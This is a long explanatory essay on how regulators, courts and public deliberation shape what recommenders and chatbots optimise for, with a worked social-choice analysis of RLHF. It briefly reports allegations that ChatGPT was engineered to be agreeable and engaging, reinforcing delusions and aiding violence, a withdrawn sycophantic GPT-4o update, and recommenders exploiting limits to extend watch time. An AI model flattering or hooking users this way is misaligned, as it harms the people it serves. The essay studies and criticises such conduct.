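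The November case goes further still, because the Commission objected to the way the system chooses videos. According to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), officials told journalists that it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender and, to their knowledge, the first such action anywhere. That claim needs a small qualification, since both earlier cases also asked for changes to recommenders, but those cases were about a bundle of features, most of which would keep people scrolling through any feed.

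The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more videos about sadness, isolation or body image to users who show interest in them. Investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. One video of what someone eats in a day is harmless, but officials argued that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable person's mental health. TikTok could not resolve this complaint by deleting a few bad videos, because it concerns the learned policy and what it rewards.

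The remedy is ambiguous, because an app could use what people say they like without changing what its recommender pursues. Suppose the imaginary video app asked teenagers which topics they liked but kept rewarding its recommender for minutes watched. The recommender would learn to find the videos on those topics that were hardest to stop watching. For the objective to change, the teenagers' answers would have to count towards the reward.

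A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, has a similar gap. The act, which the Commission introduced in September 2026, would ban platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Read literally, it would permit a reward function with a weight of 0.99 on minutes watched and 0.01 on survey answers.

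### What the audits contributed

Audits do not appear among the main evidence in any of the three cases. In February and July, the Commission listed the companies' risk assessments, internal documents and data, their answers to its questions, scientific research and interviews with experts. In the November case, investigators also analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

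The Commission may have read the audits without mentioning them. But KPMG skipped some of the matters under investigation at TikTok, and an auditor that waits for the regulator can give it little new to investigate.

The companies' own risk assessments were more useful. Officials said that TikTok had identified some of the problems itself but had not analysed them properly. According to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026), TikTok's 2025 report acknowledged that repeated viewing could harm people even when each video was acceptable. But TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category of "online engagement risks", which also included dangerous challenges. It rated the category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

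TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models that avoid recommending many similar videos in a row. Isola points out that the report omits how much repetition they allow. TikTok supported its lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules, although dispersion deals with videos that do not break them. It measured its user controls by how many people used them, without showing whether they worked. The Commission tested such controls and concluded that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

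TikTok apparently had a way to get better evidence. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin describes, an internal review showed that the company had kept a control group of about 10% of its users, who did not receive changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing the groups could have shown whether the changes worked, but withholding them left millions of people without the protection, including Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. An auditor with access to such an experiment could have asked what it found and who approved it.

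### No final decision yet

All three findings are still preliminary. The companies can inspect the Commission's evidence and reply before it decides whether to fine them. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" and said it would challenge them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). TikTok did not immediately respond to Martin's questions about the November findings.

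The maximum fine would be about $12 billion, or 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The outcome is uncertain, partly because the DSA requires platforms to reduce risks but doesn't specify what a recommender should optimize for. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the Meta case legally contestable and argues that its significance is better understood as strategic and symbolic.

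### American trials and settlements

Courts in the United States have moved faster in some respects. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features of Instagram and YouTube, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and had failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded $6 million in damages, Scientific American reports. That sum will not trouble either company, but a negligent design can injure many people, each of whom may have a claim.

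A much larger case went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Dozens of states accused Meta of designing its apps to drive compulsive use by young people and misleading the public about the risks. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company focused on how often and for how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental well-being, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Associated Press, 2026). His testimony described what Meta optimised for, and the states were asking a jury to hold the company responsible for it.

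On 26 August, before the jury reached a verdict, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing, and the judge entered the agreement the same day. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts the guaranteed payments at about $12.2 billion over ten years. Meta will owe another $5 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar restrictions and the larger of them make comparable payments.

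Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day across its apps and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent relaxes the rules. It must hide the number of likes from them. By late December 2026, it must let them choose a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. Meta must offer this choice prominently every 90 days, unless the teenager turns off the reminders.

These are real changes to the product, but they leave the default recommender's objective the same. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes critics who object that the agreement does not address infinite scroll or default algorithms "designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms". The two-hour limit is a constraint, in the sense used earlier. A recommender rewarded for minutes watched gets no extra reward for trying to keep a teenager past the limit, but it can still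 learn to extend a teenager's use from 40 minutes to two hours.

Videos of at least 22 minutes do not count towards the two-hour limit, an exception that such a recommender might also exploit. Meta may not suggest switching to these videos when a teenager reaches the limit, but a recommender could build the habit of watching them earlier in the day. Whether this happens will depend on what Meta rewards the recommender for.

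Auditing has a clearer role here than it had in New York. Meta and a committee of attorneys general must agree on an independent auditor, who will have access to staff, systems and raw data. The agreement also gives the auditor specific standards that Meta did not write alone. For example, any commercial method Meta uses to estimate ages must mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults. The auditor will also receive data on whether the compulsory pauses reduce heavy use, which is much more informative than a count of how many people saw them.

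Meta must write a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies social media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents who have heard for years that Instagram is safe for their children will not be able to check that claim against the reports.

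TikTok reached a similar settlement with Alabama in September, just before trial. It will pay at least $100 million, limit teenagers in the state to two hours a day, block them overnight and offer a non-personalised feed, according to Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*. European officials told journalists that the agreement "does not go as deep" into the recommender as their own case. The Commission is indeed asking for deeper changes, but it has not yet reached a final decision, while Alabama's agreement is already signed.

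Settlements may also achieve things that American legislators could not, because a company can agree to limits that it might have defeated as restrictions on speech. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers complained the states had won concessions from Meta that would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them. But a few lawyers negotiated these rules for millions of teenagers in private, without the public hearing that a commission or legislature would normally hold.

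### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Their central claim, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), is that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds the allegation that this design encourages people to spend more time with the chatbot.

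OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections," will keep adding safeguards, and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. Florida had already sued the company in June, and the Canadian province of British Columbia had sued in September. The eight new cases are at an early stage, so the states' claims remain allegations.

They could still reveal evidence that no published audit has. American plaintiffs can use *discovery*, which makes the other side hand over relevant documents before trial. The states' case against Meta relied heavily on internal research obtained this way, according to EPIC, a US privacy group. Discovery against OpenAI could show whether it kept the Model Spec's commitment on time spent on the site, although a settlement might keep the answer private.

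### How often has an objective changed?

As far as outsiders can tell, none of these laws, investigations or lawsuits had made a company replace the objective of a default recommender or chatbot by early December 2026. But platforms do not publish their reward functions, so Meta or TikTok could have cut the weight on watch time this autumn without announcing it. Like the students who searched for New York's missing audits, the public cannot tell whether companies did nothing or did not disclose what they did.

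The optional feeds come closest to changing what systems pursue. A chronological feed does not optimise for anything, so a teenager who switches to it is no longer subject to the recommender's objective. But the old objective still applies to everyone who stays on the default feed, and those most absorbed by that feed may be the least likely to leave. The European feed case could achieve more because it concerns what people get by default.

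Two clear changes to objectives came without an order from a regulator or court. Facebook dropped the extra weight on emoji reactions, and OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that rewarded a thumbs up. OpenAI took about a week, compared with the Commission's two or three years. Public criticism can therefore work quickly when a fault is easy to see and the company wants to fix it, but the public has no assurance that the company won't restore the old reward once people stop paying attention.

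Authorities have concentrated on features and time limits, which are easier to check than a system's aims. An official can see whether infinite scroll is off by opening the app, whereas "less engagement-oriented" could describe almost any reduction. The Commission would need to turn that phrase into a test. For instance, investigators could set up accounts, tell the app they do not want weight-loss videos, and then linger on every one they see. If the feed kept filling with such videos, it would still be prioritizing watch time over users' stated wishes.

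The authority would still have to decide which objective should replace the old one. A teenager may say explicitly that she wants weight-loss videos, and a feed designed to follow her stated wishes would show them to her. Her parents, her doctor and the people who make the videos may each want the app to do something else.

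## Can many people's preferences be combined into one objective?

Chatbot developers run into disagreements like this whenever they ask people to rate answers. In RLHF, they usually show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a single score, however much the raters disagree.

Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. If $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, the model gives the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$ as

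$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, while an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Combining raters' preferences into one objective works well when the raters share a standard and sometimes make mistakes. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also treats real conflicts of values as noise around one correct answer.

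*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that, under some idealised conditions, the method settles those conflicts with fitted rewards that rank answers in the same order as the *Borda count*, a voting rule. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. Developers were therefore applying a voting rule without realising it, and nobody had voted to adopt that rule.

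### A hundred people and three answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Answer A argues for the ban, B sets out both sides, and C declines to discuss it. Of 100 people, 51 rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 49 rank them B, C, A. Raters drawn evenly from this group compare every pair of answers equally often.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to each rival | Average share | Borda points | Fitted reward |
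|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (argues for the ban) | 51% over B, 51% over C | 51% | 102 | 0 |
| B (sets out both sides) | 49% over A, 100% over C | 74.5% | 149 | 0.71 |
| C (declines) | 49% over A, 0% over B | 24.5% | 49 | −0.80 |

(Only the differences between rewards matter, so the table sets A's to zero.)

Narrow majorities prefer A to B and A to C, yet the fitted reward model gives B the highest reward. Everyone prefers B to C, so the model fits best when B's reward is well above C's. A nearly ties with both, so its reward falls between theirs. The model therefore predicts that 67% of people would choose B over A, although only 49% do.

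The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. For example, the model predicts that A will beat B 33% of the time and C 69% of the time, which averages 51% and matches A's actual average. An answer's actual average is its Borda count on a different scale. Because raising an answer's reward always raises its predicted average, the answer with the highest Borda count must have the highest reward.

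The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Developers can therefore change the winner through their choice of comparisons, even if nobody's preferences change. If they collected more than about 25 times as many comparisons of A with B as of each of the other pairs, A would come first. If they left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would beat B by 51 to 49.

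They could also take a majority vote on each pair before training, as Halpern and colleagues report many prominent developers do. This replaces Borda's rule with Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win, so A would win both its contests and come first. An engineer might record any of these changes as data cleaning.

### The case for the compromise

The economist Eric Maskin gives the best reason to accept B as the winner, although anyone who believes in majority rule will think it is the wrong one. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2025) uses an example with the same pattern of preferences but a 55–45 split. In the car example, the 49 people put C between B and A, which suggests that they like B much more than A. The other 51 put B directly below A, so they may not mind B very much.

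Maskin proves that an observer who cannot tell the options apart in advance is right, on average, to infer a stronger preference between two options when someone ranks a third between them. Borda's rule uses this information, and Maskin shows that it is the only continuous rule that does so while meeting several mild conditions. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the result from an idealised continuous population to finite groups.

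The inference can still be wrong for a particular group. Suppose each person marks the answers out of 10. If the 51 give A, B and C marks of 10, 9 and 0, and the 49 give them 0, 10 and 5, B averages 9.5 and A only 5.1. But if the 51 give marks of 10, 1 and 0, and the 49 give 8, 10 and 9, A averages 9.0 and B only 5.4. Each person ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so a method that uses only the rankings cannot distinguish the two cases.

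The inference is also less reliable for chatbots because a model usually writes the answers that people compare. If it wrote ten slightly different refusals, the 49 people would rank all ten between B and A, which would make their dislike of A look much stronger. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, though someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as duplicates.

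Borda's rule also doesn't reliably protect a minority that cares strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less often, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously hurts those who need the money. When people choose only between mentioning the grants and leaving them out, their choices don't show how much they care, and Borda's rule gives the same result as majority rule.

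People can also manipulate the Borda count. If 48 of the 51 supporters of A falsely chose C over B whenever they compared the two, B would fall to 101 points and A would win with 102. This would take near-perfect coordination. Paid raters who never meet are unlikely to manage that, but it would be easier for a campaign that asks its supporters to vote on a chatbot's answers.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

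Since Borda's rule has these faults, it is natural to look for a rule without any. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some reasonable requirements cannot all hold together. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, when there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

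- It works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking agrees.
- There is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Majority voting on each pair can break the second condition. If one person ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A reward function cannot reproduce this, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's and C's higher than A's. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a reward function can represent the majority's choices if and only if they contain no such cycle.

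Borda's rule avoids cycles but breaks the last condition, since removing C changes the order of A and B. Maskin considers that condition too strict because it forbids using where people rank C as evidence of how strongly they prefer A to B.

Some political theorists go too far when they conclude from Arrow's theorem that the will of the people is an illusion. The theorem leaves open rules that use grades instead of rankings, and rules for when people's preferences follow a pattern. It also doesn't explain why B won among the 100 people. Their majority votes contain no cycle and put A first, B second and C third, so B won because of the training method.

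Residents' preferences about the pedestrian's weight $w$ are probably *single-peaked*, meaning that each resident has an ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have such preferences, the middle voter's ideal beats every other value in a majority vote. If five residents' ideals are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1 and 2, the winner is 0.6, which favours plan Q. The residents could settle $w$ by voting, without any paradox. If they also disagreed about the longest acceptable wait and other features of the plan, there might be no such middle position.

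### Rules chosen for a stated purpose

Some researchers start with conditions that a reward model should meet, then look for training methods that satisfy them. The simplest condition is unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher reward. Borda's rule meets this condition, but a real reward model may not, because it calculates every score from the same limited set of parameters. Changing a parameter to fit one comparison also changes how well the model fits others. Training tends to favour the kinds of comparison that are most common or that most affect the overall fit, so the model can give the higher reward to an answer that everyone ranked lower.

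Researchers showed in 2024 that linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can violate unanimity by overruling raters who all agree. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width from two upwards. They also showed that linear models satisfy unanimity under idealised data, in which the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers evenly. Developers may therefore do better by choosing comparisons carefully than by building a larger reward model. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (October 2026) presents an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than a linear Bradley-Terry model. These results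 concern simplified models, so they do not show how often a commercial chatbot's training overrules unanimous raters.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose replacing the single winner with a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities for the answers that no other set can beat. One lottery beats another if, on average over many draws from each, more people prefer its answer to the other's. In the three-person cycle above, the maximal lottery gives each answer a one-third chance. The researchers show that developers can approximate this lottery with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer to those of any competing model.

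A maximal lottery still gives the 49 people nothing in the car example, because A beats both its rivals and is therefore chosen every time. When the lottery does mix answers, two people who ask the same question can get opposite replies by chance. That is tolerable for a chatbot, whose replies already vary, but would be hard to defend in a system that decides who receives a welfare payment.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

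*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how poorly a training method can do, in the worst case, at satisfying people on average. It gives each person's satisfaction with an answer a value from 0 to 1, then divides the best achievable average by the average the method delivers. The largest possible ratio is the method's *distortion*. A distortion of 5 means that people might get only a fifth of the satisfaction they could have had.

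Some distortion is unavoidable, because a choice between two answers shows little about how strongly a person prefers one. The minimum distortion depends on $\beta$ (beta), which measures how consistently people choose the answer they prefer. At a $\beta$ of 10, someone who values one answer 0.1 more than another picks it about 73% of the time. At that $\beta$, every method has a distortion of at least 5 if each person makes only one comparison. The minimum grows with $\beta$ because people who choose very consistently make the same choices whether their preferences are weak or strong.

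For large $\beta$, the distortion of Nash learning is close to this minimum, which is about $\beta/2$, while the distortion of RLHF is at least about $\beta$. The gap widens in practice because developers usually keep the trained chatbot close to the original model. Nash learning's guarantee still holds under that restriction, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$, or have no limit, depending on how developers select the pairs.

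This is a strong argument for Nash learning if the aim is to avoid the worst outcomes for average satisfaction. But the guarantee is for the worst case across all possible populations, and RLHF may do better for a particular one. With the first set of marks in the car example, Nash learning would choose A, with an average of 5.1, while RLHF would choose B, with an average of 9.5.

Developers could also collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person instead of one can reveal how many people hold each type of view. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. This data seems worth collecting even if a developer keeps its current training method, because it would at least show where a single score hides a serious conflict.

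### Several objectives instead of one

Another way to deal with disagreement is to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to do this, using ratings from people who had judged either how helpful or how harmless an answer was. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25% of cases. A model that ranked answers by the low end of their ranges did so in 13%, and was only slightly less accurate at assessing helpfulness on ordinary questions. This caution suits conflicts over safety, but it would give a few strong objectors a near-veto over any controversial answer.

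Developers can also train several reward models, one for each group of people with similar views. They can then let users choose between the resulting chatbots, show several answers side by side, or adapt one chatbot to each user. In the car example, 51 people could get A and 49 could get B, so everyone would get their favourite answer, which no single objective can achieve.

The risk is that people who already support the ban would hear only arguments for it. Halpern and colleagues note that some researchers want limits on personalisation for this reason. Someone would have to set those limits and decide which groups get their own model, since a group that wants help harassing its neighbours should presumably not get one.

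Separate objectives work best when each person's choice affects only that person, as with the tone of a chatbot's replies. Drivers and pedestrians at a road junction, however, have to share one signal plan. The video app falls in between because it could let each teenager set an objective, but creators would still respond to what most teenagers chose.

### What mathematics leaves to politics

An auditor could use these results to work out which voting rule a developer's training method resembles, and to report that B won although a majority preferred A. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that building a chosen voting rule directly into training would make such trade-offs explicit and easier to audit. Calculating what is lost under each rule cannot settle whether a city should care more about a narrow majority or a broadly acceptable compromise.

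Even the aim of raising average satisfaction is open to dispute, because choosing to add people's scores rather than multiply them is a decision about fairness. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The two answers have the same average, but multiplying the scores ranks the first higher, because $2 \times 2$ is more than $3 \times 1$.

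Every voting rule also needs a list of voters. In the car example, the 51 to 49 split might be reversed if the developer also asked commuters who drive in from outside the city. It is debatable whether commuters should have a vote, and whether residents' votes should count for more. Bachmann and colleagues, whose proposals for collective control came up earlier, think people should decide such questions democratically, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. This seems right, but the council also needs members and a voting rule. In practice, an existing body such as a legislature has to start the process under rules it already has.

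Someone also has to draw up the options. If the model that writes the candidate answers never produces B, nobody can vote for it. The reward model's design also matters. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model turns each answer into a list of numbers and must give the same reward to any two answers with the same list. A crude list might merge a balanced answer with a refusal. A more detailed list separates them, but can also expose cycles in people's preferences that no single score can fit. In experiments with preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a medium level of detail often fitted best. Engineers would naturally choose the level that fits best, and in doing so would partly decide which answers count as different options.

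Supporters of deliberation have a good reply to much of this. Voting theory usually takes preferences as given, but people can change theirs after hearing others' reasons. If discussion persuaded two of the 51 that B was better than A, B would beat A by 51 to 49, and majority rule and Borda's rule would agree.

Discussion can also help people who still disagree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist David Miller suggested that deliberation can make preferences single-peaked, which would prevent cycles. Residents might come to see a dispute over signal plans as mainly about how much weight pedestrians should get, and then settle on the middle value. Christian List and colleagues reported evidence in 2013 that deliberation sometimes has this effect.

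Discussion won't always lead people to agree. A good discussion may raise considerations people had missed, such as buses, cyclists and air pollution, and leave them with more to disagree about. And no mini-public could discuss each of the many thousands of comparisons that go into a reward model.

The members may also remain divided after four weekends of discussion. They would then have to vote, and Borda's rule could select B even if 51 of them preferred A. It would be much fairer to choose the voting rule at the start, before anyone knows which answer it will select.

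## What happened when the public was asked to set an AI system's goals

Several AI companies have asked members of the public how a system should behave, so they have already had to choose a rule for combining people's views. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reports that by 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all commissioned projects based on deliberative democracy.

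Three of these efforts are documented in enough detail to compare. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a model on principles that Americans had voted for. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey that compared people's preferences with the company's Model Spec. Since 2022, Meta has held community forums in which people discuss a subject in small groups before giving their views. The table covers its 2023 forum on chatbots.

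| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Meta, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region | About 1,000 people in 19 countries who could read English | 1,545 people in representative samples from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US |
| What they decided | Which written principles a chatbot should follow | Which of four answers to a prompt was best | Which principles should guide chatbots |
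| How this became rules | Researchers reworded the most widely supported principles as training instructions | Researchers and a model turned disagreements into proposed edits to the Spec | Meta discussed the findings with its product teams |
| What changed | An experimental model | Guidance on political content | Plans for chatbot memory and the default manner of AI agents |
| Who had the final say | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |

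### Anthropic's public constitution

A survey company recruited the participants for Anthropic's experiment. The researchers screened out anyone who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have removed many people the technology would later affect.

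Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and ideas that could not be implemented through training. For example, they dropped a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity because the model had no way to do so. That was a fair technical judgement, but it also removed a contested question from consideration. An AI agent with access to email could now make such reports.

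To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers used software that sorted participants into two groups whose members tended to vote alike. They then gave each statement a score for *group-aware consensus* (GAC), which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Here $s$ is a statement and $g$ is a group. The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, the score a statement gets with about 85% agreement in each group. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 83% of all participants would support it, because the larger group had nearly twice as many members. The statement would still score only 0.57 and be excluded.

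This rule comes close to giving the smaller group a veto. It also favours statements too broad to divide anyone. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could overcome party divisions. But broad wording may explain much of the agreement. People who nearly all support a respectful chatbot can still disagree about whether it should ever tell a user that their religion is false.

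The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.723 for engineering reasons. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and they wanted the same number in the public one so that their training method would probably work without changes. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

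The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
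| Helpfulness, as judged by human raters | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, as judged by human raters | 0 points | 22 points |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group | Higher for every group |

The raters' points are Elo scores, as used in chess, where a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. That difference was barely significant. Huang and colleagues also label the score "harmlessness" in their text but "harmfulness" in their results table, so it isn't certain which model did better.

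The clearest improvement was a reduction in social bias, measured by whether the model relied on stereotypes when the context did not contain the answer to a question. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

The model trained on the public's principles matched the public's political opinions less closely than the standard model did. This is consistent with the participants' request for impartiality, since the model more often declined to give political opinions. It was more willing to provide facts. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the scientific consensus is that it wasn't, while the standard model refused to answer.

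Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures how closely the model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how well models trained on them follow individual principles.

Anthropic had no obligation to use the public constitution in its products. In March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

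### OpenAI's survey and the changes it turned down

OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of principles. Its researchers chose prompts for which the best answer might be a matter of opinion. Each participant took 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking.

To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, but guessing would score about 50% if that figure counts pairs of answers. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. So it might have agreed with people even where the Spec's wording didn't clearly favor their choice.

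Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned them into proposed edits in two ways. A researcher read people's answers and drafted changes, and separately, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. The researcher, but not the automated method, picked up that people would want the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so they could not say whether it had understood them.

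OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It updated its guidelines on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) lists two changes that OpenAI did not adopt: allowing political content tailored to a particular audience, and allowing erotica.

OpenAI had good reasons for caution. Someone who ranks a single tailored message may see no harm in it, but a campaign could use thousands of them to manipulate voters. Participants had also judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or the risk that users would rely on a chatbot emotionally.

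The survey did little to constrain OpenAI's later decisions. In October 2025 the company said it would allow erotica for adults after all. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). By March 2026 the company was backing away from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) links the retreat to problems in testing and a new focus on business customers. OpenAI apparently made both changes without asking the survey participants again.

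### Meta's forums

Meta's forums give people more time to think. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs them as *deliberative polls*. Participants answer a survey, read briefing materials, talk in groups of eight to ten, question experts, and then answer the survey again. Meta provides internet access and childcare to those who need them. In some forums, a control group answers both surveys without joining the discussions. If participants' views change more than the control group's, the discussions are the likely cause. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes an October 2024 forum in which nearly 900 people in five countries deliberated and 1,033 others served as controls.

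In Meta's 2023 forum, participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots should use people's past conversations, as long as users know about it. *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that this result informed the company's strategy on chatbot memory, and that the forum helped a design team choose a more neutral default for AI agents. "Informed" could mean anything from training a new reward model to presenting the result in a meeting. Meta is more specific about an earlier forum on harassment in virtual reality, which it says played a direct role in adding a tool that detects speech in public virtual worlds and can mute it.

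Meta also chooses the questions. In 2024 it asked how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should provide them. Participants supported agents that remember conversations and respond to emotional cues, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. These may well be their considered views, but Meta had a commercial interest in learning how to personalise its agents, and much less interest in asking whether it should reward the agents for keeping people talking.

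The lab acknowledges some of the criticism. It has promised to hold calls with past forum participants to explain what Meta did with their input, and Meta has promised to publish more about the effects.

The forums have since expanded to other companies. In November 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere took part in a forum on AI agents, with 503 participants from the United States and India. *People Shaping AI*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, explains that outside organisations vetted the briefing materials. Participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial tasks, but less so if users had to approve the final action.

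That condition is specific enough for engineers to build and an auditor to check. In their published reactions, the companies welcomed the findings but did not commit to adopting the condition. According to Meta, a separate forum that month asked 550 people who should decide the rules for wearable devices such as AI glasses. That question is closer to the issue of authorisation, although Meta was again the one asking.

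### Can AI help more people deliberate?

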